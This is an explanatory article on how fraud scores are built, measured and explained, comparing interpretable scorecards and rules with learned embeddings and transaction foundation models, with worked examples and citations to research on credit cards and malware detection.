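# Interpretable scoring and learned representations in fraud detection: accuracy, explanation and hybrid designs

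## How a fraud score is built, used and judged

A fraud score is a number that a bank, card network or payment company assigns to a payment, login or account to estimate how likely it is to be fraudulent. The firm uses the score to decide whether to let a payment through, stop it or pass it to a person for review. In older systems, staff write the rules that add up to the score. Many current systems instead use a statistical model fitted to past payments, and in recent years firms such as Visa, Nubank and Featurespace have trained large neural networks on raw payment histories.

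A fraud score depends on two separate design choices, the inputs and the scorer, which people tend to conflate in arguments about "black boxes". An input can be an engineered feature, which a person designed and can name, such as the number of payments on a card in the last hour. It can also be a learned representation, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model learns to stand for a payment, a card or a history. No single number in the list has a given meaning. The scorer is the calculation that turns inputs into a score, and it can be short enough to read on a page or too large for anyone to follow.

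### From purchase to decision

When a shopper enters a card number on a website to buy headphones for €180, the request contains fairly little information: the amount, merchant, time, place and card. *TREASURE* (2025), a paper on a model that Visa trained on its own payment records, lists 21 attributes per transaction.

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the open online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control. The terminal first checks such things as the PIN, the balance and the spending limit. Hand-written blocking rules refuse requests that fit a known bad pattern, for example an internet purchase from an unsecured site. Scoring rules, also hand-written, assign a fraud score, such as 0.95 if the card's previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour ago. A statistical model trained on past payments produces its own score, and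 human investigators check the payments that the rules and the model flag.

The scoring rules and the model need more than the raw request, so the system first computes features from the card's history. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, calls the result a profile. For the headphones, the profile might show four payments in the past hour and an amount six times the card's average. Such features can matter more than the raw fields. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, trained a model on Sparkov, a synthetic set of card payments, and measured how removing inputs changed average precision, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. Average precision was 0.930 with all inputs, 0.907 without the raw amount, and 0.336 without the raw amount or any feature derived from it. Sparkov is an unusually easy dataset, though, so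 these results don't show how large the drop would be on real traffic.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) gives a limit of a hundred milliseconds for the real-time check. Radar, the payment company Stripe's fraud product, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in less time than that, according to *How we built it*, an account by a Stripe engineer from around 2023. Slower checks can run after the payment has gone through and still block the card before the thief uses it again.

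The firm then needs cut-offs. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the firm approves every payment at or below a lower cut-off, blocks every payment at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the user documentation for Radar, gives the values it uses on a scale from 0 to 99. By default, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more. Payments that score from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and go through, though merchants on some plans can queue them for review. Merchants can also have Radar request 3DS authentication, an extra identity check with the cardholder's bank. Suppose the headphones order scores 68, a member of staff looks it over, and the shop ships it.

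### What the firm finds out afterwards

Some weeks later the cardholder sees the charge and tells the bank that it is not theirs. Under Visa's June 2024 dispute guidelines, the cardholder's bank then returns the transaction to the merchant's bank, which takes the money back from the merchant if the dispute is valid. The merchant can accept this reversal, called a chargeback, or contest it with documents. Chargebacks and investigators' findings provide the labels, "fraudulent" or "genuine", used to train the next model.

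The labels are poor data, partly because very few of them mark fraud. Stripe puts online payment fraud at about 1 payment in 1,000. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank counted about 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion payments on European cards in 2024, which is 0.015% of payments, or one in 6,500, and 0.033% by value. A model that calls every payment genuine would therefore be right about 99.9% of the time or more but catch no fraud, so plain accuracy is useless for judging a fraud model.

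Fraud labels also arrive late. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction* gives less than a second for scoring a payment but days or weeks for investigating one, because someone has to reach the customer. Chargebacks can take far longer. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024) lists a limit of 120 days for disputes over fraud with the card present, and Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*, from a vendor in the dispute business, gives the same limit for online payments. The last few months of data therefore show less fraud than actually occurred. A firm can train on old payments whose labels have settled or on recent ones whose labels have not, while fraudsters keep changing their methods. This change is known as drift, and Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud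 detection model*, a review with a case study from banking, warn that a fitted model declines rapidly without retraining.

Some labels are wrong. Visa files a disputed online payment under code 10.4 when the cardholder denies making it. According to RapidCents, a payments vendor, the code can cover a stolen card, a hijacked account, a relative who borrowed the card, a merchant name the customer did not recognise, or a customer who wants the goods for free. Fraud that nobody notices is also mislabelled, because it stays in the data as a genuine payment.

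Selection is probably the worst defect. When the system blocks a payment, no chargeback follows, so unless somebody investigates, the firm never learns whether the block was right. The old model's decisions therefore shape the new model's training data. Random checks give firms some protection. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating card-fraud investigations, notes that real alert systems routinely send a random sample of payments to manual review whatever their score. Stripe modifies the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its models.

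Deng treats such random audits as necessary for acting on a score at all, and proves that a further assumption is also needed. However long the record of past labels, it is consistent both with every automatic decision today being correct and with every one being wrong. A firm can rule out the second case only by assuming some limit on how fast fraud changes. Deng then tested a procedure that automates only the score ranges that recent random audits support. With no allowance for drift, it automated 84.4% of events in IEEE-CIS, a public set of real online card payments. Analysts still had to review 24.1%, because the audits came on top of the undecided cases. The audits were simulated, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but give little indication of what a bank would see.

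### Logistic regression, boosted trees and embeddings

Logistic regression is the standard simple scorer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−z). Fitting means finding the weights that make the known labels most probable. Suppose the constant is −6.9, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 1 in 1,000, and a first purchase from a new device has a weight of 2.3. The new device then raises the odds of fraud tenfold, to about 1 in 100. The tenfold increase is the same whatever the other inputs are. A scorecard is a logistic regression with its weights converted into points. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses a scorecard as its baseline for lending, after replacing each raw input with a value for the band it falls into.

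In gradient-boosted trees, an input doesn't always count the same, because its effect can depend on the other inputs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the amount above €150? has the card paid abroad today?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds a small tree, fits another to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of its output to the total, and repeats this hundreds of times. Wu's models have 500 trees, each up to seven questions deep, and take a few millionths of a second per payment. Later questions in a tree depend on earlier answers, so a foreign payment may count as harmless on a card that bought a plane ticket last week and as alarming on one that paid for groceries at home twenty minutes ago. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) draws the same contrast for lending. A scorecard gives a level of card debt the same value on every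 applicant's record, while boosted trees can let its effect depend on payment history and the age of the file.

Embeddings replace the inputs to a fraud model. A neural network compresses the raw fields of a payment, or a long sequence of payments, into a fixed-length list of numbers from which the original data, or the next payment, can be predicted. Training on this task needs no fraud labels, which is a large advantage because there are so few. *CARTA* (2026) describes a network that turns one payment into sixteen numbers and is then frozen, so any later model can use the numbers without retraining the network. Transaction foundation models are much larger networks, pretrained on raw histories and adapted to several tasks. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, summarises one of them, PRAGMA, which comes in sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It was pretrained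 on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to tasks including fraud detection and credit scoring.

### Four combinations

Crossing the two choices gives four designs.

| | Simple scorer | Complex scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineered features** | Scorecard: points for payments in the last hour, new device, unusual amount | Gradient-boosted trees on the same features |
| **Learned representations** | Logistic regression on a payment's embedding, for instance the sixteen numbers from CARTA | Neural network throughout, from raw payment history to score |

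The term "black box" is too vague for the models in the off-diagonal cells, which are interpretable in one respect and opaque in another. A logistic regression on embeddings has sixteen weights that anyone can print out, but a fraud analyst can't interpret a weight of 1.4 on the ninth number because nobody knows what that number measures. Boosted trees on engineered features have named inputs, but a single score from Wu's model depends on the results of as many as 3,500 tests on those inputs.

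Real systems can also fit more than one of the cells. In mid-2022 Stripe dropped the boosted trees that had worked alongside a neural network in Radar and kept only the network. The scorer is complex, but Stripe's engineers still study past attacks and design new features for it by hand. *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (2026) instead feeds learned embeddings to boosted trees, with and without ordinary features.

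### Measuring a score on a million payments

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, the rate that Stripe reports. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine payments that the system flags.

A system with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine payments, about ten for every fraud in the data. Even if it also flagged all 1,000 frauds, its precision would be only 9%. At the European card fraud rate of 0.015%, the million payments would contain about 150 frauds, and precision could not exceed 1.5%.

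Firms therefore start from an alert budget, the share of payments they can block or review. With a budget of 0.5%, the firm sorts the million payments by score and takes the top 5,000. If 300 of the frauds are among them, recall at budget is 30% and precision is 6%, and the other 4,700 alerts fall on honest customers. Wu tests budgets from 0.1% to 5%. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on fraud detection with language-model agents, fixes the false-positive rate at 1 in 10,000, which it describes as typical of production systems. That rate would produce about 100 false alarms here. Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In the example that would be 999 wrong blocks, so about half of all blocks would be mistakes even if Radar stopped every fraud.

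An alert budget also limits the precision any model can achieve. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* describes one simulated day with 55 frauds and capacity for 100 alerts. A small decision tree found 26 of the frauds, so its precision was 26%, when the highest possible was 55%. The same chapter recommends counting cards as well as payments, since an investigator who phones a cardholder checks all the recent payments at once.

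Research papers more often report a single number that covers every possible cut-off. The most common is AUC-ROC, the area under a curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC-PR is the area under a curve of precision against recall, and average precision is a closely related measure. Guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the fraud rate, 0.001 in the example, so AUC-PR values from datasets with different fraud rates are not comparable.

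Two invented models show how far the measures can diverge on the same million payments.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the frauds in the ranking | All 1,000 sit just below the 9,990 highest-scored genuine payments | 500 at the very top, 500 scattered at random |
| AUC-ROC | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| AUC-PR | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Frauds among the top 5,000 | 0 | about 500 |

Model A has a nearly perfect AUC-ROC but would catch no fraud within the budget. This happens because the false-positive rate divides false alarms by the enormous number of genuine payments, so thousands of false alarms barely change it, as *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) explains. Real models are less extreme, but smaller gaps are easy to find. In *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection*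 (2026), one random forest had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 but an AUC-PR of 0.52. For this reason, *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), where about 1 transaction in 1,000 is laundering, relies on AUC-PR and recall within the top-ranked share. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* of its chapter on metrics still describes AUC-ROC as the most widely used measure in the field, so much of the published evidence uses the less useful measure.

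None of these measures accounts for the amount of money involved unless someone builds it in. On IEEE-CIS, Wu's plain model captured 18.8% of the fraudulent dollars within a 1% budget. Multiplying each score by the payment amount before sorting raised that to 38.4%, but it cut average precision from 0.548 to 0.307 and the share of flagged dollars that were fraudulent from 89% to 33%. The better ordering depends on whether the firm is more concerned about losing money or annoying customers.

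### Interpretable models, explained models and their readers

An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow from inputs to score. In a scorecard, the list of points is both the calculation and the explanation. For a model that nobody can follow, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the score made after the model has computed it. The most common form is feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs, and the best-known method is SHAP. A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computed, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness. The reasons a scorecard gives are the actual reasons for the score, though they can be unhelpful or rest on a badly fitted weight.

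Nesvijevskaia and colleagues describe a European project, Cerberus, that deployed one system of each type, largely because of how quickly each kind of payment had to be checked. For instant transfers, which are frequent and leave little time for human review, the software firm Bleckwen used boosted trees with an added layer that interprets individual scores. For cheques, which the bank has hours to review, the consultancy Quinten used an algorithm that searches past data for short combinations of conditions and turns them into readable rules.

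People want reasons for different purposes. An analyst working through a queue of alerts needs to see quickly what looks suspicious about a payment, to confirm the fraud or release the money. A model validator, who checks a model for the bank or its auditors, needs to know how it behaves across all payments and whether it relies on anything it shouldn't. Customers and merchants want to know why a purchase failed. Since 2020, Stripe has shown merchants the features behind a decline. Authorities need arguments they can act on: TRACFIN, the French agency that receives reports of suspected money laundering, expects a reasoned case, and a court needs facts. *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection* (Jain, Kulkarni and Lin, 2025) proposes a different format for each reader, such as detailed attributions for auditors and, for customers, a plain sentence on what would have made the payment succeed.

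Supporters of interpretable scoring argue that engineered features with a readable scorer can catch nearly as much fraud as any other method, and that the reasons given for each score are true by construction. Supporters of learned representations argue that large models find patterns nobody thought to engineer features for, and that the extra fraud caught is worth the loss of readability. Supporters of hybrid designs think a firm can keep most of the accuracy and most of the readability, either by combining readable and learned parts in one score or by using one model to score and another to explain the score.

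## The case for interpretable features and scores

Defenders of interpretable scoring argue that the skill in catching fraud lies mostly in deciding what to measure. In their view, once analysts measure the right things, the choice of scoring method matters much less, so a firm may as well pick one its staff can understand.

### Features and rules that analysts write

The most basic engineered features are velocity counts, which record how often something happened within a window of time, such as the number of payments on a card in the past hour or the number of cards tried from a device today. Spending aggregates summarize the amounts spent, for example a card's total over seven days or its average payment at electronics shops. Mismatch features compare two facts that normally agree, such as the country of the card and the country of the internet connection, or today's device and the customer's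 previous devices. For the €180 headphones order, the four payments in the past hour are a velocity count, and the comparison with the card's average amount uses an aggregate.

According to *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020), traditional tree-based models without aggregate features can analyse only the current transaction. Researchers who tested aggregates on real card data found that they helped in many circumstances but not all, and that the length of the window made a large difference. A one-day total will expose a thief who empties a card in an afternoon, but may miss one who makes a modest purchase every week. A total also ignores order, so a small test payment followed by a large one looks the same as the reverse. Analysts work around these limits by calculating totals over several windows and writing extra features for the sequences they know about.

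Analysts also combine features into rules, and *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example. One fraudulent payment history showed rapid retries across several cards at one fixed amount, then more retries at a lower one. A rule for this kind of sequence matched 3.95% of the histories that led to a fraudulent payment and 0.25% of those that led to a legitimate one. The rule came from a learned model of fraudsters' behavior, but an analyst can check it against a payment log. It misses about 96% of the fraudulent histories, so a firm that relies on rules like this needs many of them.

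### Weight of evidence

Credit scorers have a standard measure of how strongly a sign separates good cases from bad ones. If a sign appears on g of G good payments and on b of B bad ones, its weight of evidence is

ln((g/G)/(b/B))

The fraction is the share of good payments that show the sign divided by the share of bad payments that show it. If the shares are equal, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the sign carries no information. A sign that is more common among bad payments gets a negative weight. A fraud score normally rises with risk, so the example here multiplies the weights by −1.

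If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, the odds of fraud before anyone looks at a payment are 1 to 999, and the logarithm of those odds is −6.91. If a new device appears on 10% of legitimate payments and 50% of fraudulent ones, it has a weight of ln(0.50/0.10) = 1.61. If an unusual amount appears on 4% of legitimate payments and 40% of fraudulent ones, it has a weight of ln(0.40/0.04) = 2.30. A payment with both signs has a score of −6.91 + 1.61 + 2.30 = −3.00, which is odds of about 1 to 20. The two signs together therefore raise the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 4.8%.

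To turn this into a scorecard, an analyst rescales the weights into whole points. If 20 points double the odds, a common choice in lending, a new device adds 46 points and an unusual amount adds 66. The retry rule would add 80. A clerk could work out the score by hand, adding 66 for the amount and 46 for the device to get 112.

### When two signs go together

Adding the weights gives the right answer only if the signs are independent, both among legitimate payments and among frauds. If they were, both signs would appear on 0.4% of legitimate payments (10% of 4%) and 20% of frauds. But legitimate customers often show both. Someone who has just bought a laptop may use it that evening to order a desk and a printer. If 3% of legitimate payments and still 20% of frauds show both signs, that group contains 29,970 legitimate payments and 200 frauds. The true probability of fraud is then 0.66%, so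 the scorecard's 4.8% is about seven times too high.

The usual remedy is to fit the weights together by logistic regression, which accounts for the overlap. The table shows the result for all four kinds of payment. Its simple sum also includes the small negative weights for a known device and an ordinary amount.

| Signs on the payment | Legitimate | Fraudulent | True fraud rate | Weights simply added | Weights refitted together |
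|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 889,110 | 300 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| New device only | 69,930 | 300 | 0.43% | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Unusual amount only | 9,990 | 200 | 1.96% | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| Both | 29,970 | 200 | 0.66% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Refitting lowers the estimate for payments with both signs to 1.2%, which is much better but still almost double the true rate. It also makes the estimate for an unusual amount on a known device worse. Two separate weights can't fix this. As long as both are positive, a payment with both signs must score higher than a payment with one, but in this data the riskiest payments have an unusual amount and a known device.

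An analyst can fully repair the score with a hand-built interaction feature, a single input with four values, one for each row of the table. Each value gets its own weight of evidence (−1.09, 1.46, 3.00 and 1.90), so the score reproduces the true rates and anyone can still read it. With an alert budget of 5,000 payments, both additive versions fill the queue with payments that show both signs and find about 33 frauds. With the interaction feature, the queue fills with unusual amounts on known devices and contains about 98 frauds.

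However, someone has to notice that this pair matters, and a hundred features make 4,950 pairs and even more groups of three. Boosted trees search for such combinations automatically, which is probably the main technical reason to prefer them to a scorecard.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for interpretable models, drawing mostly on criminal justice, medicine and lending. Rudin first argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when data are structured and the features are meaningful.

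Rudin's Rashomon set argument gives a technical reason to expect that an accurate model can also be readable. A finite dataset usually allows many different models whose accuracy is close to the best. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that a person can read. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a theorem, and accepts that finding the readable model can be computationally hard. She also draws on her team's work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made significant gains by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated.

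The condition that features be meaningful matters a great deal in fraud detection. In the two-flag example, the readable score found a third as many frauds until somebody built the right input. Rudin's claim is about performance after that work, so a firm can accept it and still doubt that its analysts will find every useful pattern in millions of card histories. The firm can learn how much they miss only by measuring it on fraud data.

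Her second premise is that a separate explanation of a black box can't match it completely. If it did, it would be an interpretable version of the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell when. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may rely on different inputs. For example, a surrogate model may use race to reproduce a criminal risk score that uses only age and criminal record.

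This premise is most convincing for surrogate models, which imitate a complex scorer with a simpler one. It is weaker for feature attribution, which doesn't replace the model. Rudin's objection that explanations can leave out too much is more relevant there. Her example is a heatmap of the pixels a network relied on to classify a photograph. The heatmap looks much the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". In a fraud queue, an analyst who sees "amount" at the top of an attribution learns that the amount affected the score, but not whether €150 would have passed.

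Two more of her arguments concern the people who use the score. The first is that they can adjust an interpretable score for information the model lacks. If an analyst phones the cardholder and learns that she bought a new laptop yesterday, the analyst can subtract the scorecard's 46 points for the new device, leaving 66. With a black box, nobody knows how far the score should fall. The second is that complicated models make mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a criminal risk score used in American courts, needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms contain an error. Typing errors matter less in payment systems, which fill in their inputs automatically, but a broken data feed can do the same damage unnoticed.

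Rudin therefore suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Whether fraud scoring counts as high stakes is debatable. A refused order for headphones does the customer little harm, but a frozen account can leave someone unable to pay rent.

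In response to the worry that people will game a transparent score, Rudin argues that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so a borrower who raises their credit score has become a better risk. This part of the argument applies poorly to fraud, because a thief who learns to stay under an amount threshold is still stealing.

### Changing the rules, and keeping them readable

Fraud teams have practical reasons for liking scores they can read. One is that they can respond to new fraud faster. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) described fraudsters as adaptive and able, given time, to get round most preventive measures. A model learns about a new type of fraud only from labelled examples, and chargebacks can take months to arrive. An analyst who spots a new retry pattern in the morning can write a rule against it that afternoon without labels, and delete the rule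 the next day if it blocks too many good customers. A readable score is also easier to correct, because an implausible weight stands out, and easier to defend when a customer complains or an auditor asks what a number means.

The ease of adding rules is also a weakness, because people add them faster than they remove them. Each rule may be a single clear sentence, but several hundred with different priorities and actions are very hard to follow together. Some rules also put cards on a blocklist, so deleting one can change later decisions that seem unrelated to it. *ARMS*, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, automatically searches for a smaller set of rules, taking priorities and blocklists into account. On real clients' systems, it removed 50% to 80% of the rules while keeping the original performance.

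That result supports both sides. A firm can clean up a rule system without giving up rules. But if more than half of the rules were unnecessary and the firms had kept them anyway, nobody had noticed the problem even though people could read the rules.

Rudin argues that a large rule set can still give a short explanation for an individual decision. Suppose a system declines a payment whenever any one of 300 rules applies, each made of a few conditions. A single matching rule is enough to justify the decline. This works well for a customer or an analyst with one alert to clear, but it doesn't help a model validator, who has to know what all 300 rules do together.

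### Inputs that a reader can understand

A short formula explains little if nobody understands its inputs. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in child welfare, where social workers used a linear regression with more than 400 hand-made features to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Most researchers call this type of model interpretable, but the features still caused most of the confusion and distrust. Some had awkward wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others made no sense to the users, one of whom couldn't see why a missing date of birth for both parents should lower the risk.

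Zytek and colleagues concluded that "interpretable feature" is too vague a term and split it into separate properties. The table lists those that matter most to decision-makers, with examples from fraud.

| Property | Meaning | A feature that has it | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes that the reader knows | Payments in the last hour | x12 |
| Human-worded | Uses the reader's natural phrasing | New device | Device known: FALSE |
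| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that the reader can reason about | Amount: €180 | Standardised log of amount: 1.7 |
| Meaningful | Gives the reader reason to expect a link with fraud | Card used abroad an hour ago | Number of letters in the email address |
| Trackable | Leads back to the raw records | Average payment, with the payments listed | Average payment, with missing values filled in silently |
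| Simulatable | Gives enough detail to recompute the value | Total spent in the past 7 days | Spending trend |

Changes that improve a model's fit often make its features harder for people to understand. Developers rescale amounts, fill gaps and split categories into yes-or-no columns, and Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing these steps before showing the features to anyone. Weight of evidence is another such step, and an analyst who sees only "2.30" on a screen can't tell that the amount was six times the card's average. Their taxonomy comes from the researchers' own projects in five fields, so it is more useful as a checklist for practitioners than as evidence that better features lead to better decisions.

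Hand-built features are not necessarily interpretable. An engineered feature such as "device risk, 90-day decayed" may mean little to anyone except its designer.

### Newer interpretable scorers

Statisticians have developed models that are more flexible than a scorecard but still readable. In an additive model, each feature has its own curve and the score is the sum of the curves, so the transaction amount might add little to the score up to three times the card's average and a lot beyond that. The modeller can add a joint curve for a chosen pair of features, which would handle the device and amount example. Rudin reports that an additive model won a prize in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, although the organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, and that the interpretable and black-box entries performed equally well. The competition was about loan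 defaults, which are much more common than payment fraud, so it is weak evidence about fraud.

Other methods search directly for a short model. Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS, which finds the list of if-then rules that minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty λ for every rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least a percentage point. A fraud team couldn't use that setting, because fraud is so rare that approving everything gives an error rate of only about 0.1%, and even a perfect rule couldn't reduce errors by enough to be included.

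Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst (2023), in *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification*, avoided the problem by searching for a formula with a high F1 score. F1 combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r) and does not count correctly approved payments. In their method, a neural network writes candidate formulas one symbol at a time from a set of feature names, constants and operations. A genetic algorithm recombines and alters the candidates, and the network learns from the top 5% of them. The firm would deploy only the final formula, not the network.

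The researchers ran the method on PaySim, a simulated set of about 6.3 million mobile-money transactions with a fraud rate of 0.13%. Their formula reached an F1 score of 0.78, against 0.82 for XGBoost and 0.81 for a random forest. It caught 67% of the frauds, compared with 70% for XGBoost, and 5% of its alerts were false, compared with 2%. The best formula was

√(external recipient + cash-out) × (amount − largest recent amount + transfer)

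Here the external recipient, cash-out and transfer features are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the largest recent amount is the highest of the recipient's last seven payments, including the current one. The model classifies a payment as fraud if the formula gives at least 0.85, which converts to a probability of 0.7. For a transfer to another bank, the square root is 1 and the condition becomes amount − largest recent amount ≥ −0.15. The whole model therefore fits in one sentence: it flags a transfer to another bank if the amount is close to the largest the recipient has recently received.

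Readers can also easily see what the formula misses. For a cash-out, the transfer feature is 0 and the amount can't exceed a maximum that includes it, so the bracket is never above zero and the formula never flags the payment. Yet all the fraud in PaySim consists of transfers and cash-outs. Visbeek and colleagues noticed this gap from the rule itself, the kind of discovery that supporters of interpretable models have in mind. Finding the same gap in a boosted-tree model would take a deliberate test of cash-outs.

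A senior fraud expert at a large international bank found the rule plausible, partly because banks have more trouble recovering money that has gone to another bank. The expert also considered it more manageable than the rules and random forests that banks typically use. However, the test used simulated fraud, which may be simpler than real fraud, and Visbeek and colleagues did not test whether the formula keeps working as fraudsters change tactics. Simplifying a model can also discard information relevant to accurate and fair decisions, according to *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on turning interpretable equations into readable rules for financial decisions.

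### Intrusion alerts and malware

Computer security teams had the same argument about network attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite a large body of research on it. Part of their answer was a "semantic gap". An anomaly detector flags traffic that differs from its training data, but the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack or something harmless, such as a new backup system. If nobody can interpret the alert, investigating it takes an analyst's time even when it is correct.

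Named features don't always close this gap. Zytek and colleagues worked with security analysts looking for infected machines, which try to contact their controllers through long lists of computer-generated web addresses. The model used sensible features, such as the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the addresses. The analysts found the relevant lines of the raw log more useful, because they had to investigate the specific addresses. A fraud analyst may similarly prefer a list of the last ten payments to a velocity count.

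*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a malware detector for Android phones that explains its scores. The software extracts text strings from an app, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. The data contained about 545,000 different strings, and each one is a yes-or-no feature. A linear model assigns a weight to every string, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains. To explain the score, the phone puts the highest-weighted strings into prepared sentences, for example to tell the user that the app requests permission to send text messages.

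The detector has 545,000 weights, too many for anyone to read, but any one app contains only a small fraction of the strings, so its score has a short explanation. The explanations matched what analysts already knew about the malware. For FakeInstaller, a family of apps that secretly send expensive text messages, three of the top five features concerned texting. The detector caught 94% of 5,560 malicious apps while wrongly flagging 1% of 123,453 harmless ones. It detected more malware than nine of ten antivirus scanners, though the scanners had fewer false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be tolerable on a phone with forty apps, but it is far too high for payments.

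Several years later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) tested the same features more strictly. The researchers first trained a model on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then on a set in which both kinds came from Google Play. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, which suggested that the model had partly learned which store an app came from. The researchers could see this directly because the features had names, whereas with an embedding they would have had to suspect it first. Even so, other researchers had for years used the original Drebin dataset, which has a similar imbalance, as a standard test.

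Drebin is still used as a benchmark. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared Drebin with four other representative Android malware detectors on apps from later years. HCC, which replaces the readable weights with an embedding, consistently did best.

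## The case for learned representations

People who build large payment models think the main weakness of interpretable scoring is that it depends on analysts to think of the right features. A velocity count reveals fraud only if someone chose to count the right thing over the right window. They think much of the evidence of fraud lies in the order, timing and connections of payments, where there are far too many possible features for anyone to write them all down.

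### Patterns that nobody turned into a feature

Patterns that depend on the order of payments are awkward to write as rules by hand. The retry rule in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* looks for two stages of retries, with lower amounts in the second. It checks every run of 6 to 12 consecutive payments and every way of dividing the run into two stages of at least three payments each, which makes 28 combinations from each starting payment for a single pattern. The researchers wrote the rule only after a learned model had singled out that stretch of payments.

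Whether a payment's timing is suspicious depends on the customer. A midnight petrol purchase is ordinary for a taxi driver but odd for someone who has never paid for anything after nine in the evening. Connections between accounts are even harder to assess, because a gang can spread its payments so that each account looks normal. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Wants Banks to Hunt Fraud Rings, Not Just Bad Charges* (2026) describes a design from the chip maker Nvidia that maps links between accounts and devices to find the whole network.

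NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* says that a traditional fraud model "evaluates isolated signals", while a foundation model "interprets behavior in context". This is unfair to traditional models, which use spending aggregates and mismatch features to supply context. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells chips that foundation models run on. A narrower, more defensible claim is that analysts can give a traditional model only the context they have thought of.

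The other argument for learned representations is speed. PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Leave Patterns, and AWS Wants AI to Follow Them* (2026) describes attackers who assemble campaigns from commercial software and alter them faster than banks can adapt. J.P. Morgan says that attempted fraud in its commercial and investment bank has grown by more than 20% in each of the last five years. To add a new engineered feature, someone has to spot the pattern, write the calculation, test it on old payments and put it into the live system. In PYMNTS's *Banks and FinTechs Are Sitting on the Most Powerful AI Dataset*, Tadas Kriščiūnas, who heads group credit data science at the digital bank Revolut, says that a new application used to take weeks or months to set up and now needs no set-up time.

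That describes setting up a new task. When a new fraud appears, a model still has to wait for labels. Before they arrive, a learned representation can provide a measure of how unusual a payment is for a particular card.

### Embeddings for merchants, cards and devices

A merchant's identification number is an arbitrary code, so the difference between merchant 4,017 and merchant 4,018 means nothing. An embedding table replaces each code with a row of numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until they help with a task, usually predicting where a cardholder will shop next.

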